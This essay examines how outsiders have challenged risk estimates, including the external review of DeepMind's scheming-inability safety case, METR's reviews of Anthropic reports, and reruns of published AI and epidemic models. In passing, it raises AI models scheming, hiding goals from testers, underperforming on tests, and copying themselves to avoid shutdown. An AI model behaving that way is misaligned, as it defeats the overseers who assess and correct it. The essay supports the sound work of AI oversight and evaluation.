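*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed the safety case, each working about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers used only public documents.

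They followed a method called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Reviewers break a safety case into claims, the arguments that connect them and the evidence for them, then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt any of these parts. The safety case passes when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion.

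Each team member first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's view. Two members then went through every element of the argument, each taking one premise, and criticised each other's findings. They attached the resulting defeaters to the relevant points in the argument. This is more useful to the developer than a general complaint that the report is unconvincing, because it shows exactly which claim needs repair.

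DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In their review, Barrett and colleagues looked for counter-examples and found two cases in which one mistaken change did enormous damage without any stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

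The CrowdStrike case contradicts the premise as DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital case is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe financial harm, $1 billion. Both cases were also accidents, while DeepMind's brief explanation was about employees who deliberately sabotage or take over a company. DeepMind could reply that it meant only deliberate harm, but it would then have to reword the premise and give evidence for the new version.

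The reviewers also checked DeepMind's supporting evidence. DeepMind cited "expert consensus" for the claim that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, but the reviewers found that the cited works supported only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. DeepMind described its evidence on workplace oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but the paper contained only a short analogy with human employees, with no formal threat model or worked example.

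The reviewers graded the test results by asking whether those results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without dangerous stealth would fail DeepMind's tests 95% of the time, and a model with dangerous stealth would fail them 5% of the time. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a model lacks dangerous stealth should become 95% confident after seeing it fail. If the tests were so narrow that a model with dangerous stealth would fail them half the time, the reader should become only about 66% confident.

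Barrett and colleagues used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of publishing numbers of this kind, because they thought the probabilities too subjective and the tests too closely related. They graded DeepMind's results as moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the abilities the tests measured, but only weak confirmation that it lacked dangerous levels of stealth or awareness in real use. The two graders found the exercise valuable for examining the evidence from different angles, but got little direct use from the grades.

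Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion:

- The tests covered too little, and DeepMind hadn't shown that the model was trying its best on them.
- DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying what that oversight consisted of, and its comparison between AI systems and employees was weak.
- DeepMind assessed only the product. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about how an organisation works.

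A counter-case shows how several doubts combine, which a list of defeaters may not. It also gives the developer something specific to answer. But a counter-case against a safety argument is not evidence that the model is dangerous, and the reviewers didn't produce their own risk estimate.

### Missing documents and weak arguments

Many of the problems came from what DeepMind hadn't published. It didn't define "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition. It didn't explain whether the case covered only the model or also the tools and memory that people might connect to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also had no hazard analysis, no account of how serious a failure would be, and no explanation of when the case would expire, even though developers work to improve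 some of the abilities that would invalidate it.

Other problems were in the argument itself, and DeepMind couldn't have fixed them by releasing every document it had. The cited works didn't support the claim about situational awareness, and the test results were weak evidence about real use. DeepMind had itself identified some reasons its argument might fail but hadn't explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

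The reviewers sometimes couldn't tell whether DeepMind had skipped an analysis or just not published it. DeepMind may have done careful threat modelling and left it out of the paper, or it may have had only the short analogy that the paper gives. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, so their criticism is less fair if it was exploratory. They praised the paper's unusual openness about its structure and evidence, and they regard its gaps as typical of the field.

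### More access and more redactions

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's March and May 2026 reviews but didn't use it. A veto would have been hard to hide, since Anthropic had let METR tell the public that the reviews were under way. Anthropic had the same right in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments didn't change their conclusions.

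Anthropic then announced new terms on 15 October, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

On 5 November, METR published two documents based on extensive private evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

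*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described AI's acceleration of its research as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

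The public wording fit a factor of 1.3 as well as it fit 1.97. Anthropic's staff survey had the same flaw, since its most sceptical answer covered everything below 50%. The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is part of Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model, which helps determine when outside review becomes compulsory.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the new arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk. In response, METR published a table of the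 important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material, but the public can't check. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, omitting both "likely" and the limit to well-specified tasks.

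### Private access compared with public text

The table compares the reviews whose conclusions bear on a published verdict.

| Reasoning under review | What the reviewers used | Their view of the conclusion | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on sabotage, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, checklist answers, one staff interview | Agreed | Revised the report and changed some training practices |
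| Anthropic on sabotage, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed, with two major disagreements about the reasoning | Revised the report, which removed eight issues |
| DeepMind on scheming, April 2026 | Public documents and one clarification | Found the argument inadequate for a high-stakes release | No change reported |
| Anthropic on automated research, May 2026 | Public report and a private supplement | Agreed, but because of outside evidence | Was expected to correct two statements |
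| Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed | Redacted most of the key evidence in the related assessment |

METR needed private access to find factual mistakes. It could not otherwise have learned that one employee hadn't answered the survey question, that a checklist answer was wrong, or that the estimated acceleration was so close to two. Access also saved effort, because METR could settle some objections by asking a question. Without such access, Barrett and colleagues had to build their own account of the system, its possible uses and how it might cause harm. They say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing documents.

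But many of the most important objections required only careful reading. Anyone with Anthropic's public report could have noticed that it left out rapid acceleration before full automation. The objection to DeepMind's stealth premise was based on public documents and two well-known corporate failures, and thezvi found an inconsistency in the August report's ratings from its text alone. Outsiders who work this way need no permission, aren't bound by a nondisclosure agreement, and can show readers every step of their reasoning.

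METR couldn't verify everything it received through private access. In 2025, for example, it couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. METR also chose or agreed to review only certain sections. It didn't review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, one of which contained the "very low" rating that Anthropic later withdrew.

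### Reviews that came after release

There are very few cases, and most involve the same reviewer and developer. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in every review in the table. The ratings may have been right, or the companies most willing to invite reviewers may be those with the strongest arguments. A reviewer that depends on a developer's cooperation might also hesitate to reject the developer's main conclusion, although METR was willing to call the evidence "inadequate" in May.

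It is also hard to measure how much the reviews improved the reports. METR counted the issues removed, but a developer can remove an issue by finding better evidence, making a weaker claim or changing a word. The count also depends on how reviewers divide up the issues. A single team did each review, so the reviews can't show how many of the same flaws a second team would find.

None of these reviews is known to have changed a decision to release a model. Anthropic had already released Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 when METR finished reviewing the arguments about them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for months when Barrett and colleagues published their criticism. In May, METR accepted Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 partly because of what had happened since the model's release. That evidence was not available to anyone deciding in February whether to release it.

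## What happened when outsiders reran published models?

METR and Barrett's team could find weak points in developers' written arguments, but they couldn't calculate how much each one should change the conclusion. With a numerical model, an outsider can change an input, rerun it and get a new figure. Outsiders have done this with two well-known models about AI and a model of the Covid-19 epidemic. In a fourth case, reviewers recalculated the official estimate of the risk that a virus would escape from a laboratory in Kansas.

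### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He means one that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

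| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and understand their situation well enough to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
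| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities in Carlsmith's model gives about 5%, and readers can redo the calculation with their own numbers. Raising both of the 40% steps to 60%, for example, gives 11.6%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review his report and give their own estimates. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of the argument, in which readers set the six probabilities with sliders and compare their result with the reviewers'. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%. The modellers also fitted a curve to the spread of opinion, which implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% above 27%.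 These shares of experts are rough because they come from the curve rather than a count of people. A few results are blank because some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem, so an average of the remaining answers leaves out the people who disagreed with it most.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay Bates posted online under the name Froolow, kept Carlsmith's structure but replaced each single probability with a distribution based on several people's answers. Bates's best estimate of the risk was 1.6%, and he found it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. He argued that "means are misleading" when people's uncertainty about each step covers several orders of magnitude.

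Much of the gap between 1.6% and the higher figures comes from how Bates averaged. As an invented example, suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The same beliefs then give an ordinary mean of about 10% and a geometric mean of the odds, the kind of average behind Bates's headline, of about 1.6%.

The ordinary mean is the right choice if the distribution represents one person's uncertainty, but the case for the geometric mean is stronger if it represents disagreement between people. A commenter on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* called the geometric mean a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, with several exceptions. Bates's inputs were other people's answers, but he treated them as uncertainty about the world, so both sides had a reasonable argument.

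Neither average tests the model's structure. In Carlsmith's model, humanity survives if any one of the six steps fails. Experts who discussed the interactive version thought this biased the model towards optimism, although they didn't want to replace it with an equally one-sided pessimistic model. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a 70% chance, the risk is about 12%, but it rises to about 88% if survival requires six things to go right, each with a 70% chance. Another rebuild of Carlsmith's model made a smaller structural change, letting its conditions change over time, which lowered the estimate from 9.8% to 6.7%.

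Bates had entered his essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charity that wanted to know whether its estimate of AI risk was wrong. By his account, the fund would have treated a change in that estimate to 7% or 35% as a major update. But the fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, so nobody found out whether an estimate of 1.6% would have changed its grants.

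### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures team published AI 2027, a story about how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. The team supported it with a model of when AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers. The model forecasts timing rather than risk, but people who expect superintelligence soon often treat its arrival as the first step towards a catastrophe.

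Part of the model extrapolates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human professional takes. The model gives substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. One reason to expect some acceleration is that a system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

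In June 2025, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked this curve. The problem is easy to see from the equation. If the first doubling takes time T, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total time for any number of doublings never exceeds ten times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes six months, the time horizon becomes infinite within five years, whatever it was at the start. A thousandfold increase takes about 39 months and a billionfold increase only 18 months more, whereas steady doubling every six months would take another ten years. The forecast therefore depends very little on how capable AI is today. titotal, a computational physicist, also extended the model's curves backwards and found that they fit the record of past progress poorly.

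The model was only about 300 lines of code, so one person could check it in their spare time. But having the code was not enough to find all its problems. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger reports having already run the model and set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero because the curve looked suspicious. The blogger admits to missing how strange the curve was, along with several other problems that titotal found by working through the equations.

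The AI Futures team responded well. One member, Eli Lifland, checked a draft of the critique for errors, and on 8 June the team released an updated model. titotal thought the update dealt with some of the objections but that most still applied. In its reply, the team defended publishing even a seriously flawed model, partly because doing so had allowed titotal to criticise it. At the end of 2025 the team released a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than the original had. It attributed this mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point, so the change can't simply be credited to the criticism of the curve.

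Part of the dispute was over how closely a model should match past data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match. The right standard is partly a matter of judgement, because a model that predicts an acceleration may be useful even if it fits a period of steady growth badly. A flawed model can also give a better forecast than a careful sceptic. Todd's comparison of forecasts with results found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress.

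### CovidSim

The British government acted on CovidSim's results before outsiders could run the model. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London used it in a report of 16 March 2020, which projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the epidemic. The government announced a lockdown a week later. The team didn't release the code until late April, after software engineers had helped tidy it up.

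Programmers then criticised the code heavily. Some complained that the same settings could give different results in different runs. Stephen Eglen, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran the released code independently and got results close to those in the March report. This answered the suspicion that the published figures came from a programming error, but it didn't test the assumptions, because a model with a badly wrong death rate would reproduce just as well.

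In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) identified the 19 of the model's 940 parameters that most affected its results, so critics of the projected death toll could focus on those. The most important included the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before infected people isolate, and how much social distancing reduces contact between people. The relative uncertainty in the predictions could be up to three times that in the inputs.

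The model matched the recorded deaths poorly even when the uncertainty in its parameters was included. Edeling and colleagues concluded that modellers had to examine the model's structure and the policy scenarios as well as vary the parameters. Their study could help people use the model in future, but it came out almost a year after the lockdown.

### The Kansas laboratory and the missing total

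When the Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory for dangerous animal diseases in Manhattan, Kansas, American lawmakers arranged for a review before the decision. The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) was to replace an old laboratory on Plum Island in New York. It would study several viruses, including the one that causes foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among cattle and pigs. The United States had been free of the disease since 1929, and the new site was in the middle of cattle country.

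Congress ordered the department to assess the risk at the site. It told the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, to review the assessment, and blocked construction money until the review was complete.

The department's 2010 assessment called the risk from the laboratory "extremely low" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from somewhere else. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* rejected that comparison because the department had never estimated the second risk. The department also had not combined its own figures across the ways the virus could escape and over the laboratory's 50-year life. When the Council's committee combined them, it got a nearly 70% chance of an escape causing an infection outside the laboratory during those 50 years, with economic damage of $9 billion to $50 billion.

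A 70% risk over 50 years is about 2.4% a year if the annual risk is constant. If a publisher divides that 2.4% among several escape routes and reports each one separately, every figure can look small. The Council needed no new data or software to change the conclusion from "extremely low" to "more likely than not".

The 70% figure followed from the department's assumptions and was not the Council's own estimate. The committee thought the real risk could well be higher. For example, the department had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which could release large amounts of virus into the air, and had ignored the veterinary clinics next door, where sick animals constantly arrive. The committee couldn't independently check the department's results on the spread of the disease because it couldn't determine which inputs the department had used to model it.

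### A revised estimate a thousand times lower

Congress ordered a new assessment and a new review, and again blocked the construction money until the Council finished. In 2012 the department estimated the risk of an accidental release at 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year. Its estimate of the annual risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100.

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) praised the new assessment as clearer and more conventional in its methods. More detailed building plans might explain part of the fall in the risk estimate, but the committee concluded that questionable assumptions had also lowered it artificially.

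According to the new assessment, earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to cause a release than the laboratory's daily operations. That left an operational risk of only about 1 in a million a year, even though people would handle infected cattle there every day. The committee thought the department had underestimated human error and exaggerated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly by ignoring how strong the building would be. Readers who saw only the total would not know it contained large errors in both directions.

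The committee didn't have time to check hundreds of inputs, so it examined a sample. One was the chance that a worker's respirator would fail, which the department put at 2.5%. The department cited a study of people who wore respirators after Hurricane Katrina, but the failure rate in that study was about 75%, thirty times as high. The department's figure for the concentration of virus in some spills was also too low, by a factor of at least 100. It had chosen its data partly because of a 1966 paper about which cells were best for detecting the virus, and had ignored decades of later work.

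The department also averaged some quantities incorrectly, by adding 5% of the 5th percentile, 90% of the median and 5% of the 95th percentile. If those three values are 1, 10 and 100 and the quantity has a lognormal distribution, this method gives about 14, but the true mean is about 27. Reviewers could spot the mistake only because the department had described its calculation.

Three tenfold underestimates, multiplied together, would explain almost the whole difference between the two official estimates. The committee couldn't say how much of the difference the errors explained, because the department hadn't done a thorough sensitivity analysis and had treated events as independent when they weren't. It also couldn't replicate the economic results from the information provided. It judged the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" but gave no replacement figure, so the true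 risk remained disputed.

The respirators show how a published estimate can change a plan, at least on paper. Workers without respirators had contributed about half of the original 70%, and the new assessment assumed that everyone would wear them. The committee suspected that the earlier figure had prompted this change. It doubted the change was necessary, since other laboratories studying the virus had considered respirators and decided against them.

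### Did the reviews change the decision?

The Council's reviews delayed the laboratory but didn't stop it. In February 2012, while the new assessment was with the Council, the White House proposed cutting the next year's funding from $50 million to $10 million so it could reconsider the laboratory's cost, safety and alternatives. Tight budgets were part of the reason, so the cut can't be attributed to the risk estimate alone. In May a committee of the House of Representatives backed $75 million.

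On 15 June 2012, the day the Council published its second critique, senators from Kansas and Missouri demanded that the department release $90 million for construction, as KSCB News' *Leaders Press For Bio-Defense Lab Funding* (2012) reported. They could do this because Congress had made the money conditional on the review being completed, whatever its conclusions. By early 2013 the department had released $40 million for the site's power and utilities plant, according to KCUR (2013), a Kansas City radio station. Construction of the laboratory finished in 2022.

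Food Safety News (2012) reported that the department had meanwhile revised the design after the Council's 70% figure. The Council considered the later plans sound, but it judged the building separately from the risk assessment. A safer design may have been the most useful result of the process, although nobody has shown how much the Council contributed to it.

Events haven't tested either official estimate. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility’s Design* (2026) found that the laboratory was running only at the two lowest of its four safety levels and didn't yet have permission to work with the most dangerous agents. An outside review of the records meant to show that the building's systems worked identified 5 failures, 117 inconclusive items and 57 missing ones. Problems at the site included the continuity of the air supply and the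 sealing of rooms, which both help keep a virus inside. The Council warned in 2012 that the department's figures would apply only if the building and its operation matched the assumptions, so anyone who wanted to use the 0.11% today would first have to check whether they do.

### What made the challenges possible

| Model | What outsiders worked from | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Six probabilities, and other people's answers to the same questions | The headline figure, but no known decision |
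| AI 2027 | Equations, a short program and data on past progress | The authors' model and forecast |
| CovidSim | The full code and its parameter files | Knowledge of which inputs matter, after the lockdown |
| NBAF | Estimates for each scenario, cited studies and building plans | The official estimate, the design and the timetable |

Outsiders needed the code less often than one might expect. The largest change to any of the four estimates, from "extremely low" to nearly 70%, required only combining figures that the department had already published. The committee found the respirator error because the department had named its source and a member knew or had read the study. Checking CovidSim did require the code, because nobody could work out its results by hand.

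The Kansas laboratory was also the only case in which a law required an outside review. Bates and titotal chose which models to check, had no official role and could be ignored. The Council had a mandate and a panel of experts, and funds could not be released until it reported. Its first review led Congress to order a new estimate, which none of the volunteers could have achieved. But the law did not require the department to fix the faults in that new estimate before building.

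These four cases can't show how often published models are wrong. AI 2027 and CovidSim attracted critics because they were famous and had alarming conclusions, and the Kansas assessment was reviewed because members of Congress were already worried. Outsiders may be more likely to rerun models they distrust, and they have little reason to write about a rerun that finds nothing wrong, so the known examples may contain more errors than usual. On the other hand, modellers who expect nobody to check their work may be less careful, and mistakes in models that nobody examines go unrecorded.

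## What would outsiders need to contest an estimate and get an answer?

The National Research Council got a new estimate for the Kansas laboratory because Congress had ordered the review and withheld construction money until it was finished. Reviewers of AI developers have had no such backing. A developer can publish its reasoning in a form nobody can check, choose who examines it, or ignore what they find. Each of these problems has remedies, but most of the evidence that they work comes from outside AI.

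### Models too complex to check

Suppose a risk model has 400 inputs and 20 of them are badly wrong. An auditor who checks 40 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one bad input. If only one input is badly wrong, the chance of finding it is 10%, even if that input determines the result. The auditor will do better by starting with the inputs at the top of a sensitivity ranking, so the publisher should supply the ranking and the code that produced it.

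A simpler model is also easier for outsiders to check. The program behind AI 2027, for example, was short enough for one person to check alone. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor, and warned that it can give "a false sense of accuracy". They expected that a system with risk thresholds fixed in advance would need simple, repeatable models. However, a simpler model leaves more out, and its publisher should admit this.

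### Figures that look too exact

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that institutions turn to numbers mainly when outsiders distrust them. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". For example, railways, power companies and rival government agencies attacked the projects of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. The Corps responded with stricter rules for calculating costs and benefits, so it could present its choices as the results of a procedure.

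An AI developer could use a risk figure in the same way. "1 in 10,000" sounds like a measurement, and readers may forget that someone chose the inputs. But Porter's history also gives a reason to want numbers, because a published rule limits what officials can claim and lets their opponents catch them breaking it.

A publisher can discourage readers from trusting a number too much by giving its range, rounding it to the precision the evidence justifies, and listing the decisions it is too weak to support. SaferAI did the last of these when it advised against using its exact figures. Jackson and colleagues say publishers should also state whether a figure is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. Many current models cover only a few scenarios, so their totals are closer to lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company choose between two defences, but it can't show that a product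 is safe.

### Assumptions chosen to reach a verdict

A modeller who halves three inputs that are multiplied together cuts the result to an eighth, and each choice may look reasonable on its own. One defence is to fix the definitions, the averaging rule and the threshold before anyone sees the results. A similar rule for follow-up questions would have stopped Anthropic from following up only the survey answers that implied more risk. A publisher could still choose convenient rules, so critics need to be involved before the rules are set.

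In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test of their disagreement together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 with 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

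One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups by about one percentage point out of 20.

Neither group moved far towards the other, so the exercise was more useful for showing where they disagreed. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would severely damage humanity within the next thousand years, under a broader definition that included very low well-being. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong, which no test before 2030 is likely to settle.

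Disputes over a developer's report are often narrower. One might be about whether a particular model can hide its goals from its testers. Because that model already exists, the two sides have a better chance of agreeing on an experiment to test this. METR already rates its agreement with each of Anthropic's claims separately, which shows where such an experiment would be worth running.

### Reviewers chosen by the reviewed

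The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were usually higher.

For two years, the researchers changed the arrangement for some of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

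The researchers made all these changes together, so we can't tell from the result how much random assignment achieved alone. The repeated measurements are also harder to copy for AI, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe the way a technician can measure smoke again the next day. Someone could still repeat the parts of an AI audit that have a right answer, such as checking whether the safety filters were running or whether a cited study supports a number.

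Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted a similar separation. Developers would build at least the basic risk model, outside evaluators would challenge or extend it with their own information, and no organisation would audit a developer it also worked for. The paper also lists random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research.

Some reviewers do not need developers' goodwill. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". But such reviewers may see less private evidence, and METR needed that kind of evidence to find factual mistakes.

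Three American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois went furthest. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay for an independent audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). They must also publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. But the auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law, so it could confirm that a developer had assessed its risks and published a summary without deciding whether a risk estimate of "very low" was right.

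California passed two laws on 9 September. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state to develop criteria by 2028 for recognising independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. Hiring one is voluntary. A developer may pay its assessor the market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. That rule doesn't address the pressure to win future business, since a developer may not rehire an assessor who gives bad news. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments that removed a proposed state commission and minimum safety standards, but still called the law premature.

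The second law will create a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and ban unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, although its general ban on conflicts of interest may apply in some other cases.

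Virginia's law only calls for a state commission to recommend how to license auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the new profession with accountancy, in which one fraud can destroy a firm, as Enron's destroyed Arthur Andersen. But the fear of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

It is also unclear who will do the work. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) argues that the Illinois law requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) tries to define that profession. It proposes graded levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a light check from a deep one, and examines alternatives to having the audited company pay. Even a well-governed profession would face the technical problem of building tests that measure what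 assessors want, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says is still "notoriously difficult".

### Assumptions that go stale

An estimate that is reasonable when a developer publishes it can be wrong three months later. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes one way this could happen. If a model stays below an early warning threshold in Google DeepMind's tests, the company assumes that any model it builds before the next scheduled tests will stay below the dangerous level. One unexpectedly large improvement between tests would make that assumption false.

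Jackson and colleagues propose a register that lists each assumption with its evidence and the modellers' confidence in it. Workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that new evidence should trigger an update, regardless of schedule. Triggers could include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result. The next table applies the idea to three inputs of the invented model from the discussion of sensitivity analysis.

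| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers make 0.5 serious attempts a year | Police and intelligence reports | Low | A documented attack of a new kind |
| Safeguards fail in 10% of attempts | Attack tests, and logs showing that filters cover all traffic | Medium | Any traffic that bypasses the filters |
| 2% of the remaining attempts succeed | A trial with last year's AI model | Low | A much more capable model, or a trial result above 5% |

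A register works only if someone checks it. If an entry had required someone to check the logs every month, they might have found the gap in Anthropic's biological filters earlier. The register is still a proposal, and the workshop participants worried that the people who maintain risk models have too few resources to keep up.

### Risks for people who speak

Reviewers depend on people inside the company who can tell them when a published claim is wrong. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for violating policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR (Forlini,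 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their jobs and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Clear rules would help whichever account is right. Employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them, and a company that wants to protect real secrets benefits from specifying which information is secret. The Illinois law protects employees who raise safety concerns, but it may not cover someone who merely tells a reviewer that a parameter looks too low.

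Companies and outside reviewers both have legal worries. A developer could be sued for revealing a way to cause harm before it has a defence against it, so participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who disclose risks in good faith. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reports that experts at a separate workshop called for legal protections for outside testers of AI systems.

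Aviation already has a safe harbour. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others and removed their names. The aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person involved reports them within ten days. NASA has received well over a million reports, which suggests that people trust the system but doesn't show how many accidents it has prevented. A safe harbour for AI would also need limits, so that a company couldn't escape liability for a serious failure just by reporting it first.

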